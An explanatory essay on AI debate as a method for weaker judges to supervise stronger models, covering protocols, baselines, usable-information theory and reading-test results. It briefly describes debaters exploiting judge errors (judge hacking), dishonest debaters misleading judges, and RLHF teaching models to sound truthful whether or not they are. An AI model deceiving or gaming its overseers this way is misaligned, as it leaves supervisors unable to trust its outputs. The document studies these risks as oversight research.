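# AI debate when the judge has the same information as the debaters

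## The debate protocol and what the judge is allowed to see

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually weaker than either of them, reads the arguments and picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea. Researchers have since tested it on short stories, mathematics, programming problems and graduate-level science, with both human and model judges. Its clearest successes come from reading tests in which the debaters could see the story and the judge could not. Because the judge could learn about the story only from the debaters, a good score may owe more to the facts they supplied than to their arguments. Whether debate still helps a judge who can see everything the debaters see is a separate question and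 a harder test.

### Why use a weaker judge at all

Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that rate well. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how far that holds. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. They can't demonstrate a backflip in a robot's body, but most can recognize one. For other tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to notice, and raters then begin to reward whatever looks right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that RLHF under those conditions teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

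Scalable oversight refers to attempts to keep feedback accurate as models become more capable than the people giving it. Debate uses the stronger model's ability to help the judge by giving a second copy of the model an incentive to point out flaws the judge can't find.

The judge can be a model instead of a person. Human time is expensive, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for a developer to have the previous generation of model judge the next one during training. (RLAIF is RLHF with a model in place of the human raters.) This setup more or less guarantees that the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Many experiments also use weak models as cheap stand-ins for people.

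### One debate, from question to reward

The 2018 version is a zero-sum game in which both agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

In that paper's worked example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge follows a single line of objection and reply, chosen by two parties who each want to win, and never gets a full list of considerations for and against the two places.

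The debate protocol depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, an agent's best strategy against a competent opponent is to start from a true answer.

In the original debate proposal, the two agents could choose any answers, even the same one, and neither was required to lie. Later question-answering experiments mostly fix two answers in advance, one right and one wrong, and assign one to each debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having read only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript, which is at most 900 words long, and chooses an answer.

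Michael and colleagues give the judge a more active role. Their judge states a probability for each answer before hearing any argument, comments between rounds, and decides when to stop. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Before the penalty for rounds, a judge who finishes at 50% scores −1, and one who finishes at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.15. Under this rule, the judge does best by reporting honest probabilities and stopping when another round is expected to improve the score by less than the penalty.

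The developer turns the verdict into a training signal by rewarding the debaters according to it. In the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises the solution. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is *r*, the fraction of votes she receives, and Bob's is 1 − *r*, so if six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards whatever earned a higher reward in each role, without using an answer key to calculate the reward. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running the debate. Because the reward depends on the verdict, a debater may learn to win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, a failure known as judge hacking.

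This solver-and-critic arrangement is a form of proposer-critic debate, in which one model gives an answer and a second assesses or attacks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree with the proposer if it finds the answer correct.

Most experiments prompt existing models to argue, without training them further, and record how often the judge reaches the right answer. That accuracy rate is a proxy for what developers care about, since the theoretical case for debate concerns agents that have already trained against each other.

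### What to compare a debate with

The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. An accuracy figure means little without the same judge's score under another arrangement, and the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

In direct answering, the simplest alternative to debate, the judge sees the question and the candidate answers but no arguments or source text. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge. This baseline also helps detect contamination, because a model that remembers the text from its training data will do suspiciously well. In the full-source baseline, the judge reads the whole text and answers alone. Its accuracy there is a reasonable ceiling for what a judge of that ability could achieve by relying on other people's reports of the text.

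Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for a randomly assigned answer without an opponent, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would read as much per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, where a person faces one model that may be misleading them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also compares consultancy to ordinary chatbot use, where someone deciding whether to accept an answer is already in something like a consultancy.

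Random-assignment consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the only speaker argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy with a correct consultant and its accuracy with an incorrect one. Suppose a judge finds any fluent case persuasive and sides with the consultant 80% of the time regardless of the truth. It scores 80% when the consultant is correct and 20% when the consultant is incorrect, which averages to 50%. A more gullible judge that sides with the consultant 95% of the time also scores 50%. If the first judge could have reached 60% by answering directly, listening to the consultant lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. In a debate, the same judge would hear a fluent case on each side, so its weakness for fluency would partly cancel out.

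In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger makes this complaint and describes ordinary consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side deleted at random. He proposes open consultancy instead, where the model chooses which answer to defend and training rewards it for being convincing. If the truth is easier to argue for convincingly, a model that maximizes its reward will choose the truth, even if it would otherwise mislead. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy as their main baseline for a related reason. Their consultant has no critic, but it also isn't forced to defend an answer it would reject.

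Roger goes further and argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate. In his model, true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reactions on any single question are mostly noise. A debate compares two noisy impressions, so its outcome is close to random. A consultant who can't predict the noise does best by always arguing for the true answer, since that side is more convincing on average. One commenter on the post objected that this treats convincingness as a fixed property of an argument. A capable model can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone, but debate makes the judge compare them. Roger acknowledges that his model leaves out the effect of seeing the arguments together, so it shows at most that debate's advantage has to come from the interaction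 between them.

One of the experimenters gave a reason for the coin flip in a reply under Roger's post. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it on everything and score 90% without supervising anything. Random assignment prevents this and starts every protocol from the same 50% prior. For the same reason, high accuracy in open consultancy may only mean that the consultant was good. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by reporting the judge's accuracy separately for questions on which the consultant chose correctly and questions on which it chose wrongly. It also pairs open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would choose and the other has to oppose it.

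A win over consultancy shows only that the judge does better hearing two opposing debaters than a single unreliable adviser. To show that the judge does better with a debate than with no advice at all, debate must also beat direct answering. Even this is a modest test when the judge lacks the source text, since one good quotation might be enough to raise its accuracy above guessing. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they would count it as strong evidence if debate were significantly more accurate than direct answering and even, on tasks with a text, matched or exceeded the full-source baseline.

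Researchers sometimes express such comparisons as the gap recovered. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), for a different problem, the training of strong models on weak models' labels. For debate it becomes:

gap recovered = (score under the protocol − lower baseline) ÷ (upper reference score − lower baseline)

If direct answering scores 50%, a judge with the full source scores 90% and debate scores 70%, debate has recovered half the gap between the first two. That fraction depends on how the two endpoints are chosen. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, the lower one comes from training with the same judge and no critic, and the upper one from training against the true answers. The raw scores should accompany the percentage, because half of a four-point gap is only two points.

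### Who sees what

In 2018 few systems were better than people at tasks worth debating, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. In their words, this would replace "thinks better" with "knows more". Michael and colleagues did this with science fiction stories, whose contents a judge can almost never guess from general knowledge. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software certified as verbatim. On average, a round could expose at most 1.8% of a story. Without these limits, debaters could paste in the entire text, and the judge would have the same information as they did.

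Other experimenters let the judge look at the source for a limited time. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) let judges see the whole passage for 90 seconds. The sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), allowed five minutes per judgment. Other tasks have no source at all, and those that consist only of a question and candidate answers are called closed question answering.

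| Condition | What the debaters see | What the judge sees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | Question, answers, whole source | Question, answers, arguments, and any passages the debaters quote | Stories in Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues |
| Source partly readable | Question, answers, whole source | The same as above, plus the source for a limited time | The 90-second passages in Parrish and colleagues |
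| Source fully readable | Question, answers, whole source | Question, answers, arguments, whole source | Image questions in Kenton and colleagues (2024) |
| No source for anyone | Question and answers | Question, answers, arguments | Closed questions in Kenton and colleagues (2024); code problems in Elasky and colleagues |

The last two rows are shared-information settings, where the judge and debaters start from the same material. Any difference between them is then a capability gap, meaning a difference in what they know or how well they reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) creates this gap by choosing a debater that outscores its model judges on standard benchmarks and by recruiting human judges who are not experts in the subject. Because there is no source to withhold, a judge answering alone already has all the material, so direct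 answering is the same as the full-source baseline.

Hiding the source from the judge is realistic for some questions. Irving and colleagues expected some to come with more material than any person could examine, such as a 10-gigapixel image, and wanted the agents to reveal the relevant parts. Helping a judge find the right paragraph would be useful in such cases. But Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that a judge confined to short quotations is artificially limited, and that future systems will probably also differ from people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Showing the judge the source would not remove those differences.

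If debate helps only by giving the judge hidden evidence, its advantage over a judge working alone should shrink as that judge reads more of the source, and disappear when nothing is hidden. If opposing arguments also help a judge check reasoning that was already in plain view, some of the advantage should remain. The two effects are not perfectly separable, because a stronger model may recall facts that a weaker judge never learned, and to that judge those facts are new evidence, much as a quotation would be. Unlike a certified quotation, though, a recalled fact has only the debater's argument to support it.

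## How an argument can help a judge who already has the information

### The case that it can't

A short argument suggests that debate is useless to a judge who has everything the debaters have. Write X for the shared material, meaning the question, the candidate answers and any text or image that comes with them. Write Y for the correct answer and A for the transcript of the debate. If the debaters produce A from X and nothing else, then

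I(Y; A | X) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the answer Y and the transcript. It measures how much uncertainty about Y the transcript removes, on average, for someone who already knows X. A reasoner with unlimited computation could work out in advance every argument and reply the debaters might make, so it would learn nothing from reading the transcript.

Language models choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't rescue the transcript, because coin flips unrelated to the answer carry no information about it. (The assignment of sides must be equally uninformative. If an experimenter always gave the correct answer to the first speaker, the judge could learn to read the answer off the speaking order.)

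The result is closely related to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. For any function *t*, I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing X can lose information about Y but can't add any. On this view, any real benefit from debate has to come from something the judge couldn't see.

But the same reasoning would make mathematical proofs worthless to anyone who knew the axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the apparent paradoxes of information theory. Mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules of its games and a learning algorithm that can be described briefly. Classical measures count almost none of this as new information because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which no human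 or model judge has.

### Information that a limited judge can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader who can't break the cipher can't use any of it.

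Their definition makes information depend on who is reading. It begins with a set V of prediction rules, the "predictive family", which contains only the rules that this particular reader is able to use. Each rule takes some input, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. For a debate judge, V might hold whatever a non-expert can work out in ten minutes, or whatever a certain small model can compute. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

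H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over rules *f* in V, of the average of −log *f*[x](y)

In words, a rule pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the correct answer shrinks, and H_V is the average penalty of the best rule available. (Strictly it is an infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) With logarithms to base 2, a rule that always says 50–50 pays one bit per question, and a rule that is always certain and always right pays nothing. The usable information in X is the amount by which seeing X lowers the penalty:

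I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

I_V(X → Y) equals Shannon's mutual information when V contains every possible rule, but the data processing inequality no longer holds when V is restricted. Suppose *t* is the decryption procedure and V is a family of rules for reading ordinary language. Then I_V(X → Y) is close to zero and I_V(*t*(X) → Y) is greater, even though *t* uses only the message and a public key.

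A debate judge already has X, so the relevant quantity is what the transcript adds to it. *Conditional probing* (2021), which concerns the analysis of neural networks' internal representations, supplies the formula. In the notation used here it is

I_V(A → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, A)

The judge has X both before and after the debate, so a debater gets no credit for repeating it. Suppose the judge can do no better than 50–50 alone, but after the debate can give an answer with 90% confidence and be right nine times in ten. The judge's average log loss falls from 1 bit to about 0.47, so the transcript adds about 0.53 bits of usable information. The Shannon version of this quantity can still be zero.

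Michael and colleagues scored their judges using this penalty with the sign reversed, and also deducted points for extra rounds. The change in a judge's average score between the start and end of a debate therefore estimates how much the judge gained from the transcript. But their judges couldn't read the story, so the change combined the effect of new evidence with that of better use of what they already had. The same measurement with judges who could read the whole story would be closer to what the formula describes.

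Researchers disagree about how to describe this. Xu and colleagues write that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that a feature derived from the data creates no new information and only makes the existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The mathematics is the same either way, but the cautious wording suits debate better, because a debater who reasons only from the question tells the judge nothing that the question didn't already imply and contributes only the work of deriving it.

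Two features of the definition matter for debate experiments. One is that if a judge gains abilities and loses none, its uncertainty H_V(Y | X) can only fall or stay the same. An argument can't remove more uncertainty than the judge has left, so the most that debate could add shrinks as the judge improves. (The actual gain needn't shrink steadily. A judge too weak to follow the argument gets nothing from it either.)

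The other is that V has to include the option of ignoring the input, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. This option is why their measure can never be negative. Real judges depart from the theory here, because they follow their own reading habits, which may be bad, instead of the best rule in their family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can go below zero when a model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. A fluent case for the wrong answer could mislead a judge in this way, and if that happens often enough, the judge's average gets worse too.

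The measure also doesn't distinguish between checking an argument and deferring to it. A judge who defers to a usually reliable consultant gets plenty of usable information from the bare statement "the answer is B". *REV* (2022) addresses a similar problem in scoring written explanations. An explanation that only restates the answer predicts that answer very well but doesn't justify it, so *REV* is designed to measure the new information an explanation adds and to penalize explanations that add none. Debate with assigned sides partly avoids this problem because each debater asserts its own answer, and the two bare assertions cancel out.

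### Is 8051 prime?

Arithmetic gives a clear example of an argument that helps without adding information. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest from around 1960 in which he had five minutes to factor 8051 without a calculator. He was sure he had time to try every possible divisor up to the square root, about 90, but he first spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

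In a debate over whether 8051 is prime, Alice argues that it isn't and Bob argues that it is. The judge has the number, which determines the answer, so an ideal reasoner would have no uncertainty, but a judge with a pencil and one minute would have plenty. Working alone through the primes in order, the judge would have to try 23 of them to discover that 83 divides the number. If Alice writes "83 × 97", the judge can settle the debate with one multiplication.

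The judge can check Alice's factors without trusting her or understanding how she found them, and it doesn't matter how well Bob writes. As Pomerance remarks about factoring in general, a claim that some number is a factor "may be easily checked". Many other problems also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a logical formula with many true-or-false variables. Finding values that make the whole formula true can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed set of values by plugging them in.

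Alice could instead have argued that only about one number in nine of this size is prime, so 8051 probably isn't. That is true and relevant, but it doesn't settle the question, because she could make the same argument about 8053, which is prime.

Bob is right that 8053 is prime, but his claim is harder to prove than Alice's would be, because he can't just show the judge a pair of numbers. He can list the 24 primes below 90 and report that none of them divides 8053, but the judge would have to repeat the divisions to be sure. Short certificates of primality exist, but checking one takes more theory than a single multiplication, and this judge may not know that theory. The judge can still easily see that Alice hasn't produced a valid pair of factors, even though she wants to win and one pair would be enough.

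How much her failure is worth depends on how likely she was to find a factor if there was one. Call that probability *f*, and suppose the judge starts at 50% and Alice never gets a false factor past the multiplication. After she fails to produce one, the probability that the number is prime is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *f*)) = 1 ÷ (2 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.99, the judge should be about 99% confident. If *f* is 0.5, the judge should be only 67% confident. If Alice had no chance of finding a factor, her silence is no evidence, and the judge should stay at 50%. A capable model will factor any four-digit number, so here Alice's silence is nearly as good as a proof.

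*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives an example using RSA-2048, a huge number known to be composite that nobody has factored. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none below some number and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but can't say which without factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a debate. The honest debater's own argument rests on a primality test, and the debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor. They use the case as a simple illustration of a problem they met in debates about physics. The judge has to know whether a debater *should* have been able to find a flaw in the other side's argument, and sometimes the honest debater can't establish that.

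Longer arguments rely on an opponent in the same way. In the basic protocol of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Complexity-theoretic guarantees for debate build on this reduction in the judge's work, which is lost when neither debater can tell which step is wrong.

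### Hidden text, learned facts and reasoning

The proof that an ideal reasoner learns nothing from an argument assumed that the debaters used only X. That is nearly true for primality questions but not for most others, because a language model also uses what it learned in training. If that knowledge bears on the answer and isn't in X, I(Y; A | X) can be greater than zero, and even a judge with unlimited computation could learn something from the debate.

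So a debater may be ahead of a judge in any of these ways:

- **Hidden text.** The debater can read a document that the judge can't.
- **Learned facts.** The debater remembers something from training that the judge never learned.
- **Reasoning.** The debater can work out something from the shared material that the judge can't work out alone, or not in the time available.

Removing the document that only the debaters can read takes away just one of their advantages over the judge. Whether the remaining advantage is in facts or in reasoning depends on the task. Among the closed tasks of Kenton and colleagues, PrOntoQA consists of synthetic logic puzzles and GSM8K of school mathematics problems, so each question contains nearly everything a good enough reasoner would need. MMLU covers college-level subjects from across the curriculum, and many of its questions require knowing a particular fact.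 If debate helped on MMLU, part of the reason could still be that the debaters gave the judge evidence, drawn from the model's memory instead of a document.

In one debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one debater argued that United States policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft, and the other argued that the policy concerned exploratory research. A judge could not work out which is right just by thinking about the question, because the answer depends on knowledge of the policy.

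If one debater recalls a specific regulation and the judge has no source to consult, the judge can only check whether the claim fits with what they already know. The opponent's reaction doesn't help much either, because a debater assigned to the other answer has a reason to dispute the claim whether or not it is true. An unexpected concession would be more informative.

The boundary between facts and reasoning isn't sharp. A judge who has forgotten that a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b) can confirm it by expanding the brackets, so Alice could safely remind the judge of it. Such reminders are safe only if the judge can test them against something it already has. The judge usually can't test historical dates or laboratory results this way.

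Lechner and colleagues think that learned facts may turn out to be the larger part of what separates advanced AI from its supervisors. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (here, a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any physical computer. They infer that even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest computational problems. When a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures, it has more likely learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If they are right, the factoring example makes debate look more useful than it is, because the judge may not be able to check the most valuable things a strong model knows the way one can check factors by multiplying them.

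Barnes and Christiano worry about something similar. They distinguish knowing something through step-by-step reasoning from knowing it by generalizing from data, and debate is mainly a way of verifying the first kind of knowledge. They think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert may be confident from having seen many similar cases. An honest debater in that position can be right and still have nothing the judge can check.

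### How much checking a debate needs

A toy model shows how these considerations turn into an accuracy figure. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any experiment's data. Suppose that after reading a debate the judge can settle a share *v* of the questions by checking something, and is always right about those. On the remaining questions the judge goes by its impression of the arguments and picks the honest side with probability *w*. Then

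accuracy = *v* + (1 − *v*)*w*

With *v* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.6, the judge's accuracy is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. A judge who would have scored 50% alone gains 22 percentage points from the debate, while one who would have scored 80% loses 8.

Let *p* be the judge's accuracy alone. Debate breaks even when *v* + (1 − *v*)*w* = *p*. Collecting the terms in *v* gives *v*(1 − *w*) = *p* − *w*, so

*v* = (*p* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

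If *w* is already higher than *p*, this is negative, and debate helps even when the judge can check nothing. Otherwise the requirement rises quickly with the baseline:

| Chance of picking the honest side without checking (*w*) | Judge alone scores 60% | Judge alone scores 80% | Judge alone scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | None needed | 33% | 67% |

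Each entry is the share of questions that the judge must be able to settle by checking. At a baseline of 90%, even a judge with fairly good instincts about arguments must be able to settle two-thirds of the questions this way.

The model makes the harsh assumption that the judge drops its own opinion whenever it can't check. If the judge who scores 80% alone would get only half of the checkable questions right without help, it must get about 93% of the others right. Debate then adds 15 points by correcting the judge's answers to the checkable questions and loses 23 by swaying it on the rest. If the judge had kept its original answers on the rest, it would have scored 95%. But if the judge could already answer all the checkable questions, the debaters' proofs gain it nothing. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter would have to count how many wrong answers the debate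 corrected and how many right ones it spoiled.

Among real judges with high baselines, accuracy has risen after debate for some and fallen for others. In the experiments on little-known technologies, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% before the debate to 90.40% after it (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068), though the fall could plausibly be chance. The two judges started with almost the same accuracy and read the same kind of debate, but ended up more than eleven points apart. A judge with a high baseline has more room to fall than to rise, but how it handles the arguments still matters. Elasky and colleagues similarly distinguish judges who verify a critic's claims from judges who merely summarize them as testimony, and they measured how often each happens.

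A judge's wrong verdicts matter more if a developer trains on them. In the toy example, 28% of verdicts reward the wrong side. Lechner and colleagues studied how such errors spread, using a model in which the debaters learn only from verdicts and never see the true answers. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right. If the judge's feedback can be wrong in *k* rounds, the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k* for every learner. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, *k* corrupted answers cause roughly *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These results assume the errors fall wherever they do the most damage. A real judge's errors may be less harmful, or may allow judge hacking.

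## Hidden source texts and the full-source baseline

### The reading test and its quotation checker

The best-known experiments in favour of debate use QuALITY, Pang and colleagues' 2022 set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Crowdworkers read a whole text and wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Other crowdworkers then tried the questions, some with unlimited reading time and some with only 45 seconds. If careful readers get a question right and hurried readers get it wrong, the answer is in the text but isn't easy to find.

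Khan and colleagues applied this filter strictly. Their questions were about science fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept a question only if every unhurried reader answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the hurried readers got it right. From each question's four answers, they kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had rated most tempting.

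Debaters used tags to mark quotations from the story, which the judge couldn't read. A program then searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw matching quotations labeled "verified" and the rest labeled "unverified". Judges were told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

The checker confirms only that the quoted words appear in the story. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in one story is travelling together. One debater claims they are missionaries and quotes a relative who looks forward to having lots of babies in a new community. The other claims they want money and quotes the grandfather boasting about a hundred million dollars. Even if both quotations pass the check, a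 judge who hasn't read the story still has to decide which one matters.

Verified quotations are the only statements about the story that the judge can accept without trusting the debater. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer was right.

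### Debate compared with reading the story

In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters. It drafted 16 arguments for each turn, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. The model judge was by design as capable as the debaters and lacked only the story. The 21 human judges, who had all passed a trial phase, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge in the tests of Khan and colleagues | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Full-source baseline |
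|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | Not measured |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over direct answering for both kinds of judge. The model's 48% accuracy is no better than guessing, so there is no sign of contamination.

But the model judge did much better still when it read the story itself. It scored 92.5%, against 75.6% with debate (the unrounded version of the 76% above), so it made more than three times as many mistakes with the debaters' help as with the text. The gap recovered is

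(75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 ÷ 44.5 ≈ 62%

Khan and colleagues report 60% for a larger set of 400 questions. The same calculation for consultancy, using the scores in the table, gives about 13%.

Whether 62% is impressive depends on whether the judge could have read the story. The judge read at most 900 words of debate about a story several times that long, and got well over half the benefit of reading the whole story. That is a large improvement for a judge who can't read the story, but a judge who can would answer more accurately by reading it directly. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that every model judge did best on their reading tasks when it had the article.

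Neither score comes from a judge who had both the story and the debate. With the story alone, the model judge scored within 7.5 points of perfect, so the debate could have raised its score by at most that much. These figures don't show whether it would have raised the score at all.

### Why the human gap is uncertain

Khan and colleagues did not test human judges who had read the full story. As a reference, they used 89%, the accuracy Pang and colleagues had measured among unhurried readers on QuALITY's hard questions. With that figure, the formula gives (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or 97%, which would mean that a debate helps a person nearly as much as reading the story.

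The 89% figure covers hard questions that some of the unhurried readers got wrong, which Khan and colleagues had excluded. People who read the stories would probably score higher on the remaining questions, which is why the paper calls 89% a lower bound. A new group of readers would presumably still score below 100%, because the researchers kept only questions that every original reader got right, and some of those readers may have been lucky.

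Debate recovers 80% of the gap if the true figure is 95%, and 70% if it's 100%. Nobody measured that figure, so the estimate ranges from 70% to 97% depending on the value assumed.

The other parts of the comparison don't match well either. Pang's readers chose among four answers, while the debate judges chose between two, so the judges were more likely to guess correctly. The 60% for direct answering comes from a separate experiment with 24 different questions. It's safe to say that people who couldn't read the story did much better with a debate than without one, but how close they came to people who could read it is unknown.

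### Quotations without arguments

To find out which parts of the debate helped, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of it. In one, the debaters could only quote from the story, in another they could only argue in their own words, and in the third they did both as usual. GPT-4-Turbo was again both debater and judge.

The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made its verdicts considerably less accurate, and the same held in consultancy. The paper's explanation is that free text mostly helps whichever side is wrong, because that side needs it to explain the passages away, while a debater with the right answer can usually find a passage that supports it.

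This is the most direct evidence that debate's success on QuALITY comes from showing the judge hidden evidence. The adversarial format may still have helped, though, because two opponents chose the quotations, each looking for passages the other would rather leave out. It is also weak evidence about judges who have the story. Arguments did harm here partly because the judge couldn't catch false claims about the plot. If the judge could check the story, the same arguments might be harmless, or even help the judge find the relevant page.

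The human judges seem to have worked in much the same way. In a survey partway through the study, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also reviewed every debate that a human judge got wrong, about 12% of the total, and tagged the causes, often more than one per debate. In 67% of these debates, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. An invalid leap of logic by the judge contributed to only 2% of the wrong verdicts. Argument did matter in some cases, since the correct debater had failed to respond properly to the other side in 26% of the wrong verdicts.

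Varying the number of rounds is another way to test how much rebuttal helps. The debaters write simultaneously, so they can't rebut each other until the second round. If rebuttal accounted for much of debate's benefit, accuracy should rise after the first round. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held steady in longer debates, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate. The researchers kept three rounds for their main tests to give debaters time to criticize and defend. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

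This affects how to read the paper's headline result, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate judges. Khan and colleagues set 20 versions of their debaters against one another and rated them by how often they won. Judges were more accurate when they judged debates between two copies of a highly rated debater. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants led judges to more wrong answers. But the stronger debaters also tended to use more and longer verified quotations. Some of what the ratings measured as persuasiveness may therefore be skill at finding the right passage, which helps a judge who can't search the text for it more than one who can.

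### Experienced human debaters

Michael and colleagues tested the same kind of question with people as debaters. Their 19 participants, who took turns debating and judging, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The researchers dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough. For comparison, they also ran sessions in which GPT-4 debated and people judged.

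| Sessions in Michael and colleagues | Number | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New characters quoted per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by ten points (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 arguing, the two did not differ significantly. The researchers added consultancy about four months after debates began, and the participants changed during the study, but partial controls were run to check whether this had produced the result.

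The last column is the judge's log score minus a penalty for extra rounds. A judge who reported 50–50 and stopped at once would score −1. Only the judges of human debates did better than that on average. Judges in the other three settings averaged below −1, even though they were right 74% to 80% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of this. Overconfidence is another likely cause, because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and in every setting judges who said they were more than 90% sure were wrong more often than that implies.

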